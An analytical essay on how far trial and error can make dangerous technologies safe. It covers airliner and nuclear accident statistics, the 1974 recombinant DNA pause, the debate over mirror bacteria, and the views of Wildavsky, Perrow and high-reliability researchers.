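Downer uses Concorde as an example. The supersonic airliner cruised at 1,354 miles an hour, more than twice as fast as ordinary jets. It needed an unusual wing, heat-resistant alloys and a nose that drooped so that the pilots could see the runway. Only 14 entered service. They flew from 1976 to 2003 and had one fatal accident, in July 2000, when an Air France Concorde crashed after taking off from Paris.

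Concordes flew very little, so one crash in 27 years is a less impressive record than it sounds. Downer gives about 50,000 flights, against 232 million by the Boeing 737 over the same period. Both numbers look wrong. AirDisaster's *Accident Rates By Aircraft* gives about 80,000 flights for Concorde up to the end of 2004, and 76 million for the 737. *Aircraft Safety Statistics*, a newspaper article reposted on a travel forum, gives just under 80,000 for Concorde at the time of the crash.

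The figure for the 737 is the more serious error. Boeing publishes the number of aircraft of each type destroyed and the rate per million flights, and dividing the number by the rate gives the flights in millions. The two older families of 737 had together made about 136 million flights by 2025. The next family had been in service for only about five years when Concorde retired, so it cannot account for the other 96 million flights in the figure.

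Downer's conclusion still holds after the correction, though it is less certain than he suggests. By AirDisaster's figures, Concorde had 12.5 fatal events per million flights, about 20 times the 737's rate of 0.62. But Concorde's rate is based on a single crash. An airliner as safe as the 737 would have had about a 5 percent chance of at least one fatal accident in Concorde's 80,000 flights. Before the crash, the same method would have ranked Concorde as the safest airliner in the world.

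The cause of the crash also fits his theory imperfectly. A strip of metal on the runway burst a tyre, a piece of the tyre hit the wing, and fuel leaking from a tank caught fire. French investigators found 57 earlier cases of burst or deflated Concorde tyres, and in six of them debris had pierced a fuel tank. The danger came from an unusual design, but these earlier cases had already revealed it. The operators had made only limited changes, so this accident resembles Challenger's at least as much as Aloha's.

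### The Boeing 737 MAX

The 737 MAX appears to be the opposite case, because Boeing kept to a 1960s design, yet two new aircraft crashed within five months. In 2011 American Airlines ordered 260 jets from Airbus and 200 from Boeing. Boeing decided to update the 737 again to compete with Airbus's more fuel-efficient aircraft, according to a case study from the University of Michigan's Ford School.

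The Boeing 737 MAX's new engines were larger and sat further forward, which tended to push the nose up in some conditions. Boeing added software called MCAS that automatically pushed it back down. MCAS relied on one sensor at a time, and if that sensor was wrong, the software could push the nose down repeatedly while the pilots tried to raise it. Boeing did not explain MCAS in the pilots' manual. According to Communications of the ACM, the reason was commercial. If the MAX counted as a small upgrade, airlines could avoid expensive simulator training and Boeing could avoid detailed scrutiny by the FAA.

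A Lion Air MAX crashed off Indonesia on 29 October 2018, killing 189 people, and an Ethiopian Airlines MAX crashed on 10 March 2019, killing 157. Both aircraft were less than four months old (Daniels 2020, *The Boeing 737 MAX Accidents*). In both crashes, a faulty sensor reading had set off MCAS.

Learning began quickly after the first crash but did not go far enough. Within ten days Boeing had sent airlines a bulletin, and the FAA had ordered them to add instructions to the flight manual. That December, an FAA analysis estimated that the MAX fleet might have about 15 more fatal crashes over its lifetime if the software was not corrected. The agency let the fleet keep flying while Boeing worked on a correction. After the second crash, regulators grounded the MAX for 21 months and Boeing lost more than a thousand orders, as Sterman and Quinn (2023) recount in *Boeing's 737 MAX 8 Disasters*.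 Boeing counts no further fatal losses of the MAX up to the end of 2025.

Downer attributes the MAX disasters to avoidable design shortcomings and to a change in Boeing's priorities. He sees the same decline in the January 2024 failure, when a panel blew out of an Alaska Airlines MAX because factory workers had not replaced its bolts. He argues that regulators could never perfectly define a "light modification", so the system depended on manufacturers who understood why caution mattered and were willing to pay for it.

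That diagnosis is plausible, and the crashes partly fit his theory, since the old 737's excellent record was no evidence about software it did not have. But the theory has a weakness, which is that somebody has to decide whether a change is small enough for past experience to apply, and a few lines of software can matter more than a new wing. Experience cannot settle that in advance, so engineers have to use analysis and tests, the methods whose limits Downer stresses. An industry with a long safety record also has a commercial reason to describe new things as old ones.

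### How many reactor-years a claim needs

If accidents happen independently at a constant rate, n reactor-years without one give 95 percent confidence that the rate is below about 3/n per reactor-year. This rule follows from the probability of having no accidents in that time, e^(−rate × n), which drops to 5 percent when rate × n is about 3.

To show in this way that reactors suffer core damage less than once in 100,000 reactor-years, a regulator would need 300,000 reactor-years without a case. With some 430 reactors in operation, that would take about 700 years. Airlines, by contrast, would need three million flights without a fatal accident to show a rate below one per million flights, and they make that many in about four weeks.

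The rule also reveals a gap in Downer's argument about aircraft. He says service records have confirmed the reliability regulators calculate. Confirming a rate of one failure in a billion hours would take three billion hours without a failure, but Boeing estimates that all the Western-built jets it tracks have flown a total of 1.97 billion hours since 1959. Service records can confirm that whole aircraft rarely crash, which is what passengers care about, but nobody has directly verified the billion-hour figure for a particular system on a particular model.

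The shortage of operating experience is far worse for reactors. Downer calculates that if the roughly 400 reactors of 2011 had all run without an accident since the start of the nuclear age, their combined experience would still be about ten times too small to demonstrate what regulators require. Reactors also vary more than airliners do. Types include pressurised water, boiling water, heavy water and gas-cooled reactors, each with several generations, and builders adapt individual plants to local earthquake and flood risks. Nuclear regulators therefore have to predict safety from tests and models, which aviation regulators only appear to do.

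Experts who call a foreign accident irrelevant, as some did after Fukushima, make this problem worse for themselves. Downer observes that if Chernobyl's explosion is not evidence about other reactor designs, then one design's years without an explosion are not evidence that another is safe. Each type would then have to build up its own 300,000 reactor-years.

### What the nuclear record shows

Reactors have had accidents, so the record can at least show that the rate was not extremely low. Downer cites two estimates made after Fukushima. M. V. Ramana put serious meltdowns at about 1 in 3,000 reactor-years, and Behnam Taebi and colleagues gave a range from 1 in 1,300 to 1 in 3,600. The world had accumulated about 14,500 reactor-years by then, so that range implies four to eleven damaged reactors. The figures differ mainly because of choices about whether to count Fukushima as one accident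 or three, and whether to include small early reactors where only some of the fuel melted.

Downer says that these rates are much higher than official assessments predicted, though how much higher depends on the prediction. International guidance has set a target for core damage of no more than 1 in 10,000 reactor-years at existing plants and 1 in 100,000 at new ones. If the true rate had been 1 in 10,000, the probability of three or more accidents by 2011 would have been about 18 percent. At 1 in 100,000, it would have been about 1 in 2,000. The record therefore rules out the stricter figure for the reactors of that period, but the target for existing plants remains just about credible. If each of the three meltdowns at Fukushima counts separately, even that target looks doubtful.

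No power reactor has melted down since Fukushima, in something like 6,500 reactor-years. If the rate were one meltdown per 3,000 reactor-years, the chance of seeing none in that time would be about 11 percent, and at one per 1,300 it would be below 1 percent. So the highest estimates are probably too high for today's reactors, but the record is still too short to show that the rate has fallen below one per 3,000.

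### Whether the rate fell after major accidents

Core damage is too rare to show a trend, so some researchers have looked at a wider range of accidents. The largest such study, *Of Disasters and Dragon Kings* (2017), by Spencer Wheatley, Benjamin Sovacool and Didier Sornette, ranked events by cost in dollars, partly because the official seven-point scale did not match the damage. The rate of accidents costing more than $20 million had fallen since the 1970s, with a significant drop after Chernobyl, and settled at about 0.003 per reactor-year, or slightly more than one accident a year worldwide.

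After Three Mile Island, the cost of a typical accident fell by a factor of about 3.5, but the distribution of costs acquired an extremely long tail. In the curve the researchers fitted, an accident that has passed a given cost has roughly a 28 percent chance of passing ten times that cost. Chernobyl and Fukushima together cost nearly five times as much as the other 173 events combined. The researchers estimated a 50 percent chance of another accident at least as costly as Fukushima within 60 to 150 years, leaving aside any improvements made since 2011. The industry seems to have learned to prevent ordinary accidents, but it is not clear that it has learned to prevent the worst ones.

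Lina Escobar Rangel and François Lévêque thought a simple average was misleading because reactors and regulation change over time, so in 2014 they used a model that gives recent years more weight. In that model, Fukushima increased the estimated risk of a meltdown somewhere in the world in the following year by a factor of ten.

A hypothetical example shows how one accident can raise an estimate so much. Adding an eleventh accident to ten old ones raises a simple average by a tenth. But if the model has discounted the ten old accidents until together they count as a ninth of a new one, the eleventh raises the total tenfold. The result therefore reflects how far the estimate had fallen during the quiet years before 2011 as well as what happened in Japan. The accident reduced the confidence those quiet years deserved, but it did not make reactors ten times more dangerous.

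Both studies depend on lists of accidents that the researchers assembled from scattered sources, because no official body publishes a complete historical record. Minh Ha-Duong and Venance Journé, who built such a list in 2014, warned that their results were uncertain because the definition of a nuclear accident is vague. Using a dollar threshold adds to the difficulty, because a long shutdown can cost more than $20 million without bringing the fuel close to melting, while a near miss like the one at Davis-Besse in 1977 may cost little. Wheatley and colleagues also counted accidents at other nuclear facilities, such as fuel plants, and then divided by the number of reactors.

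These objections cast more doubt on the exact figures than on the general conclusions. In a 2016 paper on the frequency of nuclear accidents, Suvrat Raju allowed for safety standards that varied between regions and over time, and still found the record incompatible with the very low rates the industry had calculated. The fall in ordinary accidents is also consistent with the American figures for unplanned outages. It is uncertain how much of the improvement came from learning and how much from closing the oldest reactors.

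### What one reactor can reveal about another

Nuclear engineers can fairly reply to Downer that they do not have to treat each reactor as a single object. Different plants use similar pumps, valves and diesel generators, and these fail often enough to measure. If 95 American reactors each test two generators once a month, they produce 2,280 attempted starts a year. A failure rate of 1 in 100 would produce about 23 failures, so engineers would soon notice a dangerous increase. Precursor programmes like the NRC's add evidence about combinations of faults.

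Physical knowledge also applies across designs. Decay heat follows the same laws in every reactor, and overheated fuel cladding reacts with steam to produce hydrogen whether the plant is in Pennsylvania or Japan. Engineers can measure how a particular reactor responds to boiling or control rod movements without waiting for an accident. Soviet engineers found the flaw in Chernobyl's rods this way in 1983.

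Downer accepts that some lessons are general, such as not putting all the backup generators underground, so his claim that a fundamentally different design has to start almost from the beginning is too strong. But the engineers' reply is strongest for faults in single components, and the major accidents mostly came from connections between components. Flood water disabled generators that had worked in tests, and operators at Three Mile Island turned off pumps that had started correctly. Counting successful starts would not have revealed either danger, and a model includes such connections only if somebody has thought of them.

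The industry could also gain experience faster by building the same reactor many times. France did this with a few standard designs, which let its operators apply a lesson from one plant to dozens of others. But reactors built to the same design also share its faults. After inspectors found cracks in emergency cooling pipes at one French plant in late 2021, EDF had to keep about a dozen reactors shut for checks and repairs, and in 2022 French nuclear output fell to its lowest level in more than thirty years. A country that gets most of its electricity from one family of reactors cannot easily shut them all, whereas an airline can ground one model and fly another.

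Downer wants governments to plan for meltdowns as well as try to prevent them. In 1957, American officials studied the possible consequences of a major accident, but he argues that after the Reactor Safety Study of 1975 they concentrated on showing that one was too unlikely to matter. At the time of Fukushima, the NRC's fallout models extended only 50 miles from a plant. Downer also questions building several reactors side by side, which saves money but allows an explosion at one to disrupt work at the next. The benefit of spacing reactors out is clear without knowing the true probability of a meltdown, although the cost is harder to justify if a meltdown is less likely.

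## Recombinant DNA and mirror bacteria: precautions before any accident

When experience builds up too slowly to show that a technology is safe, people can restrict it before anything goes wrong while they study the danger. Biologists have proposed this for their own research more than once. In 1974 they paused some experiments with recombinant DNA, which combines genes from different organisms, and resumed them in stages as tests suggested the danger was small. In 2024 a group of scientists argued that nobody should create mirror bacteria, hypothetical organisms built from mirror images of the molecules in all known life.

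### The pause of 1974

In 1971 Paul Berg, a biochemist at Stanford University, planned to put DNA from a virus that can cause tumours in animals into a common bacterium of the human gut. Some colleagues feared that the altered bacteria might infect a laboratory worker and start an epidemic of an unknown disease. Berg cancelled the experiment, but worry about similar experiments grew. In July 1974 a committee of the National Academy of Sciences asked scientists to postpone those that seemed most hazardous until they understood the risks better. The request had no legal force, but scientists complied.

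In February 1975 an international conference at Asilomar, California, agreed that most of the work could go ahead with precautions and that the most dangerous experiments should still wait. The precautions were to be strictest at first and to change as knowledge improved. The National Institutes of Health (NIH), the US agency that funded much of this research, issued detailed rules in June 1976. The biosafety levels that laboratories now use worldwide also go back to Asilomar, according to ORF Middle East.

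The NIH banned six classes of experiment, including growing more than ten litres of altered bacteria, releasing them outdoors and giving drug resistance to organisms that cause disease. For all other experiments, the precautions increased with the possible hazard. The most hazardous permitted work needed a specially built laboratory with air locks, shower rooms and equipment to decontaminate the air.

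Scientists also had to use "biological containment", which meant that for the more dangerous experiments they could put new genes only into bacteria too weak to survive outside the laboratory. Most used K-12, a laboratory strain of the gut bacterium *E. coli*.

### How containment makes an error correctable

In a hypothetical accident, a worker swallows ten billion altered bacteria. If the bacteria survive so poorly in the gut that their number halves every hour, they will be gone in about a day and a half. If their number instead doubles every hour, a single bacterium will become ten billion in the same time. Whether the organism can multiply outside the laboratory therefore matters much more than how much of it escapes.

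When the bacteria are weakened, the laboratory can find out how the worker swallowed them, change its procedures and carry on. Containment makes the error small enough to learn from, though it doesn't prevent it. Morone and Woodhouse call containment the ideal solution where it is achievable, because it removes the potential for catastrophe and lets people go back to trial and error.

### Testing the danger in advance

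Scientists then tested whether the altered bacteria could establish themselves outside a laboratory or pass on their new genes, and whether those genes could make them dangerous. In at least four sets of studies, volunteers swallowed up to ten billion K-12 bacteria, all of which died within a few days. A two-year study found no K-12 in the stools of 64 people who worked with it.

The study of workers is weaker evidence than it sounds, because finding no cases among 64 people is compatible with a true rate of nearly 5 percent. The feeding studies are more convincing, since few accidents would involve such large doses. Even so, some strains of *E. coli* can settle in the gut under certain conditions, such as during antibiotic use.

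The NIH also paid for a deliberate attempt to make a dangerous organism. Researchers put the DNA of a virus into *E. coli* and gave the bacteria to mice. Only one of 13 combinations caused illness, and at a much lower rate than the virus alone. Critics pointed out that this was still a new route of infection. In hamsters, similar bacteria caused no tumours under normal conditions but did when researchers inserted two copies of the virus. The tests found hazards only in narrow circumstances, and most scientists were reassured. The NIH relaxed its rules four times between 1978 and 1982, and by the spring of 1982 it no longer had a category of banned experiments.

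The public was slower to relax. Scientists left Asilomar thinking they had calmed people's fears, but Time's *Doomsday* describes how newspapers responded with scare headlines. In 1977 members of Congress proposed 16 bills to regulate the research, none of which reached the floor. Some critics suspected that scientists had stopped voicing doubts once they faced outside regulation, and that the NIH was too close to research it funded. Morone and Woodhouse think self-interest probably played some part but cannot explain the whole change, because nuclear experts went on disagreeing in public even though the Atomic Energy Commission had also both funded and regulated their field. They think the main difference was that biologists could test their fears.

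### Morone and Woodhouse's five strategies

Of the five technologies that Morone and Woodhouse studied, recombinant DNA came closest to being managed with all the strategies they recommend. The first is to protect against the worst outcome, as the NIH did with containment and bans. The second is to err on the side of caution while the danger is uncertain, which includes requiring those who want to proceed to show that the work is safe. The third is to test the danger in advance.

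Regulators cannot test everything, so they also have to set priorities. With recombinant DNA, researchers concentrated on the worst cases and on K-12, the E. coli strain that most laboratories used. The last strategy is to learn from experience and tighten or loosen the precautions accordingly. This is ordinary trial and error, but it begins only after regulators have limited how much harm an error can do.

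Many technologies do not allow all five. Nobody can contain a change in the atmosphere or run a realistic trial of one. Engineers could melt a reactor on purpose in a remote place, but they would see only one of the many ways a meltdown can develop. For such technologies, regulators have to rely more on preventing errors, and much of their evidence about the danger is theoretical.

### Caution, luck or a mistaken fear

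By the time Morone and Woodhouse wrote in 1988, scientists had done thousands of recombinant DNA experiments without any known harm to health. While the strict rules applied, the lack of harm could have meant either that the barriers worked or that the organisms were harmless. After the NIH removed most of the barriers, there was still no known harm. This made the second explanation much more likely, so most of the early precautions probably prevented nothing.

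The precautions were not a mistake, since nobody knew this in 1974. The delay was also fairly short. Only seven months passed between the committee's request and Asilomar, although some experiments had to wait years longer. A long general ban would have done much more harm by delaying human insulin and other medicines that engineered bacteria went on to produce. Aaron Wildavsky, who in 1987 published a criticism of added safety devices in nuclear plants, thought that advocates of precaution tended to overlook such losses.

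### Why mirror bacteria might be uncontrollable

Many of the molecules of life can exist in two mirror-image forms, like a left and a right hand. All known organisms build their DNA from right-handed units and their proteins from left-handed ones. A mirror bacterium would have every such molecule reversed. Evolution could not produce one, because it works in small steps and would have to reverse everything at once.

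No mirror organism exists, but *A Policymaker's Guide to Mirror Life* (Kalra, Nicotra and colleagues, 2026) estimates that scientists might be able to make one in 10 to 30 years. Chemists can already make large mirror proteins and stretches of mirror DNA thousands of units long. Biologists are trying to build ordinary cells from non-living parts. If both efforts succeed, someone could combine them to make a mirror cell.

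The main warning came in December 2024, when 38 scientists working in nine countries set out their reasons for concern in *Confronting risks of mirror life* (Adamala, Agashe et al., 2024), published in the journal Science. Some had hoped to create mirror bacteria one day, and most had at first doubted that the risk was serious.

They first argue that a mirror bacterium could find enough food. It could not easily use many ordinary nutrients, but some nutrients have no handedness, and ordinary *E. coli* can grow well on those alone. These nutrients are common enough in nature, and inside animals, to support bacteria. Engineers could also give a mirror bacterium the ability to digest ordinary sugar.

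Bacteria regularly get through the skin and gut lining, and a healthy immune system kills them. It must first recognise their molecules, which depends on shapes fitting together. In experiments, mirror proteins resisted being cut into the fragments that the immune system uses to detect foreign proteins, and they did not reliably provoke antibodies. Mirror bacteria might therefore multiply unchecked in people, animals and plants. Outdoors, the viruses that kill ordinary bacteria could not infect them, and many predators might be unable to digest them. Adamala and colleagues could not rule out lethal infections in a large fraction of plant and animal species, including humans.

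Weakening the bacteria worked well for K-12, but it would not solve the problem with mirror bacteria. Scientists could make a mirror bacterium dependent on a chemical found only in laboratories, but it might evolve out of that dependence, or somebody might make a mistake. Once the weakened version existed, a skilled engineer could remove the safeguard fairly easily, or another laboratory could copy the method without the safeguard. Doctors might be able to treat some patients, but not the plants and animals in forests and oceans.

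Testing a mirror bacterium would be difficult too. Researchers could feed K-12 to volunteers because they already had it and had good reason to think it was harmless. An equivalent test of a mirror bacterium would require first making the organism people fear.

Adamala and colleagues therefore proposed that nobody should create mirror organisms, even with built-in safeguards, unless compelling evidence emerges that they would not be extraordinarily dangerous. They want funders to refuse to fund this work. They also want to stop anyone from making a complete mirror genome or a full set of mirror proteins. Research on individual mirror molecules could continue, because these break down slowly in the body and may make good drugs.

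### What scientists dispute

A British roundtable of scientists and policy experts found the outcome harder to predict. *Mirror life* (2025), the Government Office for Science's summary of the discussion, notes that the mismatch that hides a mirror bacterium from the immune system might also stop it from causing disease, for instance by keeping it from invading cells. Nobody knows which effect would be stronger. The participants expected some current antibiotics to work against mirror bacteria, and there was some consensus that mirror organisms were at least decades away.

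Other scientists question whether mirror life is a serious threat. Cara (2026), in *How Seriously Should We Take The Threat of Mirror Life?*, quotes one expert who takes the threat "not at all" seriously because nobody has come close to making mirror life. Richard Robinson, a materials scientist at Cornell University, says nobody knows whether such organisms would even be stable outside very controlled conditions.

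A working mirror cell is still a long way off, so there is less need to hurry, but that is little evidence of how dangerous the cell would be. The point about disease matters more because it could prove the central fear wrong. But a bacterium can do harm without invading cells. The roundtable compared a mirror infection to cancer, which takes up oxygen, nutrients and space. Researchers could reduce this uncertainty by exposing immune cells to mirror molecules, without building an organism.

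The benefits are also in dispute. Adamala and colleagues say that mirror drugs can be made in other ways. The British roundtable said that chemists could not yet produce some of the most promising ones at scale, and that mirror organisms might be used to make them. If chemistry does not improve enough, never building mirror bacteria will mean giving up more benefits than their opponents expect.

Deciding where research should stop is also hard. A limit on the length of mirror DNA would block a mirror genome and still allow short strands for medicines, but it would hamper research into mirror DNA as a durable way to store data. Some scientists would draw the line at mirror ribosomes, the cell machinery that would make mirror proteins, according to the World Health Organization's (WHO) *Questions and answers on mirror biology and mirror life* (2026).

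### Official advice in 2025 and 2026

WHO published that document in February 2026. It says that creating mirror life would have few benefits and could plausibly be catastrophic. In March the UN Scientific Advisory Board, which advises the Secretary-General, called for international guardrails well before mirror life becomes possible. An international group is preparing more detailed proposals, according to the Carnegie Endowment's *Mirror Life Policy Working Group*. The group's four leaders include the president of the European Research Council and the head of a Chinese Academy of Sciences institute.

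In *A U.S. Strategy to Prevent the Creation of Mirror Life*, Kalra, Crawford and colleagues (July 2026) urged the United States to commit to never developing mirror life, even if it suspects others of doing so, and to work with China on shared restraint. They think waiting for a warning would be useless, because containment might become impossible as soon as the first experiment succeeds.

All of this is advice, and it concerns a narrow area of biology. The National Academies' *Supporting Responsible Innovation of Synthetic Cells* (2026) concludes that synthetic cells generally do not pose fundamentally new kinds of risk, and treats mirror biochemistry as a neighbouring grey area.

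### Why a few laboratories could agree to stop

Very few people have to give anything up to keep mirror bacteria from being built. The Congressional Research Service (2025) identifies two American grants for mirror cells, both from 2019 and together worth nearly $4 million. *'Mirror life is a very, very bad idea'* (Ireland, 2026) reports that by July 2026 no research group was known to be working on a mirror organism. A handful of funders can end a field this small by declining applications, and the scientists can move to related work.

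Recombinant DNA was in a similar position in 1974. The researchers read the same journals, many relied on the same agency for funding, and they had no products on the market. A few years later some were finding lucrative openings in a new industry, and critics cited this as one reason public doubts had faded. An established industry has employees, investors and customers who would lose from a pause, and any company that stopped alone would lose business to the rest. Vinyl chloride was hard to regulate because a whole industry already depended on it.

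A voluntary pause also has to hold everywhere if one violation could be disastrous. Judging by the later tests, a laboratory that ignored the 1974 pause would probably have hurt nobody, but a single laboratory that made mirror bacteria might cause a disaster. Kalra, Crawford and colleagues expect that some people may make them anyway because they reject the warnings, think they can control the bacteria or want a weapon.

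Suppose that 20 laboratories could eventually make mirror bacteria, and that each has a 99 percent chance of choosing not to in any given year. If they decide independently, the chance that at least one goes ahead within 20 years is about 98 percent. Persuasion is therefore most useful now, while the work is still too difficult for anyone to do alone. To guard against later attempts, Adamala and colleagues want controls on materials and intermediate steps, so that anyone who tried would still face several slow, expensive and scientifically difficult stages.

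## Three views on whether trial and error can make dangerous systems safe

Biologists restricted recombinant DNA before it had harmed anyone. The political scientist Aaron Wildavsky thought that societies took this kind of precaution far too readily, and that they become safer mainly by trying things and correcting what goes wrong. The sociologist Charles Perrow thought that some systems would keep having disasters no matter how much people learned, and that people should give up the most dangerous ones. Meanwhile, researchers at Berkeley, Wildavsky's university, were studying organisations that seemed to run hazardous systems for years with very few serious failures.

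### Wildavsky's objection to "trial without error"

Four days after the Three Mile Island accident began, Wildavsky (1979), in *Trial Without Error*, defended his article "No Risk Is the Highest Risk of All". The accident looked like good evidence against him, since a greater effort to remove risk might have prevented it. He replied that nobody can know in advance how a new thing will turn out, so a rule of "no trials without guarantees against error" would forbid anything new and would have ruled out the steam engine. First models are rarely reliable, and they improve because people use them and find the faults. Fewer trials therefore leave people with fewer mistakes to learn from and more errors uncorrected.

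Wildavsky also thought that prevention could use up the resources that keep people safe. Proving that something will do no harm means ruling out one imagined danger after another, most of which would never have materialised. That leaves less money for the dangers that do. "Richer is safer," he wrote in his 1988 book *Searching for Safety*. In a passage quoted in the essay *Carrying the Fire*, he contrasted the low death toll of the 1971 Los Angeles earthquake with the far higher toll in Managua, Nicaragua, a year later.

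That comparison supports his argument less than it seems to. The Managua earthquake struck directly under the city, and prevention helped protect Los Angeles. California had introduced building rules after an earthquake in 1933, and most of the people who died in the 1971 Los Angeles earthquake were in hospital buildings older than those rules.

Wildavsky called the two strategies anticipation and resilience. Anticipation means predicting and preventing dangers before they do damage. Resilience is the capacity to cope with unexpected dangers once they appear, and to recover. Forbidding a drug until its maker shows it is safe is anticipation, while an industry that can quickly develop a drug for a new disease provides resilience. In energy policy, resilience meant having several sources, so that a country could manage if it lost any one of them. Wildavsky said he would want to limit nuclear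 power if it were likely to dominate the industry. In 2022, France had the kind of problem he had in mind, when cracked pipes kept about a dozen similar reactors shut.

### When Wildavsky allowed anticipation

*Hazards, Risks, and Enterprise* (Short 1990), a review of *Searching for Safety* and other books, reports that Wildavsky preferred anticipation when people can predict what will change and know what to do about it. If they lack either kind of knowledge, he wanted more resilience and less anticipation, because precautions against the wrong danger cost money and may do harm themselves.

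In his 1979 letter he had used a different test, guarding only against the most likely or most dangerous evils. A year earlier, in *The Prophylactic Presidency*, Wildavsky and Weiner (1978) considered a society so precarious that the slightest error could spread and cause a catastrophe. Such a society would need "to anticipate difficulties from which we could not recover". They were describing a society that had lost confidence in itself, and did not claim that America was in that position.

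These tests can conflict. The 1988 test depends on how much people know, and the 1978 test depends on whether they could recover. Mirror bacteria are poorly understood, so the 1988 test favours waiting, but they might be impossible to contain, so the 1978 test favours prevention. Anyone who quotes Wildavsky for or against a precaution has to say which test they are applying.

### How his argument fits the accidents

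The orchard and airliner cases support Wildavsky's view well, and so do some precautions that went wrong. The evacuation around Fukushima killed people whom radiation would probably not have harmed. According to Contemporary Thinkers, Wildavsky warned that banning a slightly toxic chemical with a long record might lead people to use one they knew much less about. Refrigerator makers did something similar when they replaced ammonia with chlorofluorocarbons.

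The flood at Fukushima is a harder case for him. TEPCO's engineers had calculated that such a wave was possible, but experts disagreed about their assumptions. The 1988 test would therefore favor resilience, which at a reactor means portable pumps and a generator on higher ground. But TEPCO would have had to buy this equipment years before needing it, and a company reluctant to pay for a sea wall is likely to be reluctant to pay for spare pumps too. Preferring resilience doesn't solve the problem of getting companies to spend money preparing for rare disasters.

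Short's more basic objection was that Wildavsky counted total benefits and harms but paid little attention to how they were distributed. Wildavsky held that a system stays stable only if its parts take risks and some of them fail. That is tolerable when the part that fails is a company going bankrupt, but at Bhopal the harm fell on a shanty town whose residents had not chosen the risk and knew little about the gas.

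Short also doubted that new technology must bring more safety than danger just because society has become safer. Governments contributed to that improvement by monitoring public health, which is closer to anticipation than to trial and error.

### Perrow's normal accidents

Wildavsky liked backups because they divide the risk, but they do so only if they fail independently. Perrow's work is about systems in which they don't. According to *Accidents, Normal*, his encyclopedia entry on his theory, two or more small failures in these systems occasionally combine in a way that no designer or operator expected. He calls this property interactive complexity. If the system is also tightly coupled, events follow each other so fast, and with so little slack, that the failures spread before anyone can stop them. Perrow calls an accident that arises from both properties a "system accident". It is normal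 in the sense that it is unavoidable in such a system, even if it is very rare.

Three Mile Island was Perrow's original example. Besides the stuck relief valve and the misleading light, the backup water supply to the second circuit failed. Ohio University's *Book Review Normal Accidents* explains that two emergency pumps started correctly but were pumping against valves that workers had closed for maintenance two days earlier. A repair tag hid one of the lights that would have shown the valves were closed, and eight minutes passed before anyone noticed. Perrow thought the operators could easily have dealt with any one of these failures on its own.

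He classified systems by the two properties:

| | Linear interactions | Complex interactions |
|---|---|---|
| **Tight coupling** | Dams, rail transport | Nuclear plants, chemical plants, space missions, aircraft |
| **Loose coupling** | Assembly lines, the post office | Universities, research firms |

When a dam fails, engineers can understand why, but nobody can stop the water. Unexpected things happen constantly in a university, but if a teacher is absent, a colleague can take the class. A nuclear plant has no such slack, and its operators may not understand what is happening until it is too late.

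Perrow thought that better management could not fully prevent accidents in systems that are both complex and tightly coupled. Tight coupling requires central control, because there is no time for discussion and only the people at the top can see the whole system. But complexity requires leaving decisions to the operators near a fault, because only they can work out what it is doing. Adding safeguards also adds parts that can fail. At the Fermi reactor in Michigan in 1966, a piece of zirconium installed as an extra safety feature broke off and blocked the coolant, and part of the core melted.

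Perrow therefore wanted society to abandon the systems with the greatest potential for catastrophe, shrink them, or redesign them to be simpler and more loosely coupled. In 1984 he argued for abandoning nuclear power and nuclear weapons but keeping chemical plants and airliners. After Fukushima, he still held that some complex systems "are just too dangerous to exist" (Perrow, 2011).

### Can anyone test Perrow's theory?

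Few famous disasters are system accidents. Perrow himself says that Challenger, Bhopal and Chernobyl were not, because people made large, avoidable mistakes. Even at Three Mile Island, the combination of events that surprised the operators could have been foreseen. Much of the same sequence had already occurred at Davis-Besse, and engineers had explained the danger in writing.

Perrow had another explanation for the avoidable accidents. Managers are under pressure to produce, investigators tend to blame operators, and companies pass much of the cost of an accident to the public. This explanation fits Bhopal and Chernobyl better than interactive complexity does. It is also a reason to abandon a dangerous technology if the pressures never go away. But it makes accidents inevitable because of how people behave rather than how the system is built, and reformers can at least try to change behavior.

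The sociologist Andrew Hopkins complained in 1999 that Perrow had given no way to measure complexity or coupling. Perrow placed systems on his chart by judgement, which makes the theory hard to refute. A supporter can explain the absence of a catastrophe in the dangerous corner by saying that such accidents are rare, while a critic can usually blame one that does happen on an avoidable mistake. A fair test would score many systems on both properties before looking at their accident records. Frederick Wolf tried something like this with American oil refineries in 2001 and found more accidental releases at the more complex ones. That supports Perrow, though a complex refinery also has more equipment that can leak.

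Perrow's theory also has trouble explaining airliners. He put aircraft in the same category as reactors, yet flying has become far safer. Perrow answers that most systems gradually become simpler or more loosely coupled. A jet engine, for example, is simpler than a piston engine, and air traffic controllers now keep aircraft further apart. He even allowed that engineers might one day make nuclear plants highly reliable. But if redesign after accidents can move a system out of the dangerous category, trial and error can do more than his theory first suggests.

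Dulac, Marais and Leveson (2011), in *Beyond Normal Accidents and High Reliability Organizations*, think Perrow was too pessimistic because he considered only one safety measure, redundancy. Engineers can also remove a hazard, simplify a design or separate its parts. A ship can carry lifeboats even if no one has predicted every way it might sink. Their criticism is a little unfair, since Perrow himself recommended simpler and more loosely coupled designs. They disagree with him about how far redesign can go at a price people will accept. Reactor redesign also has a physical limit, because every reactor produces decay heat that must be removed.

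After Bhopal, Perrow also argued that hundreds of chemical plants could have had a similar disaster, but only one did. The US government counted 17 releases in 20 years with the same catastrophic potential, but the wind, the time of day or the distance from houses kept the harm down. Luck may therefore explain much of a clean safety record. But governments can control some of these conditions without knowing which valve will fail, for instance by keeping housing away from plants.

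### Organisations that seem to avoid disaster

Todd La Porte and Paula Consolini published the best-known account of high-reliability organisations in 1991. They and their colleagues had studied American air traffic control, two navy aircraft carriers and the electricity grid of Pacific Gas and Electric (PG&E) in California. An ordinary company can learn from its failures because the value of the lesson often exceeds the loss. These organisations had to learn about their worst failures without experiencing them, because the harm from an accident such as a collision between two airliners far outweighs the value of the lesson.

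High-reliability organisations still made errors, but tried to catch them while they were small. Understanding Society's *High reliability organizations* lists several of their practices, including leaders who put safety first, people and channels that back each other up, constant training, and the study of near misses and imagined failures. In one well-known case, a sailor on the carrier Carl Vinson reported losing a tool on the flight deck, where an engine might suck it in. The crew sent the ship's airborne planes to bases on land until the tool was found. The sailor received a commendation the next day, whereas punishing him would have discouraged others from reporting lost tools.

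The researchers also had an answer to Perrow's dilemma about control. On quiet days, carrier crews followed the chain of command. When many aircraft were landing, authority passed to whoever knew most about the immediate problem, and even junior sailors could stop a landing. Discipline and training made this possible, because everyone knew what the others would do.

This kind of attention takes a lot of resources. In *On the Edge*, Alfred Marcus and Mary Nichols used evidence from nuclear plants to argue that organisations neglect warnings partly because they lack resources or use them badly. That fits the cuts at Bhopal and gives some support to Wildavsky's claim that richer is safer.

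### The objection that the researchers chose successes

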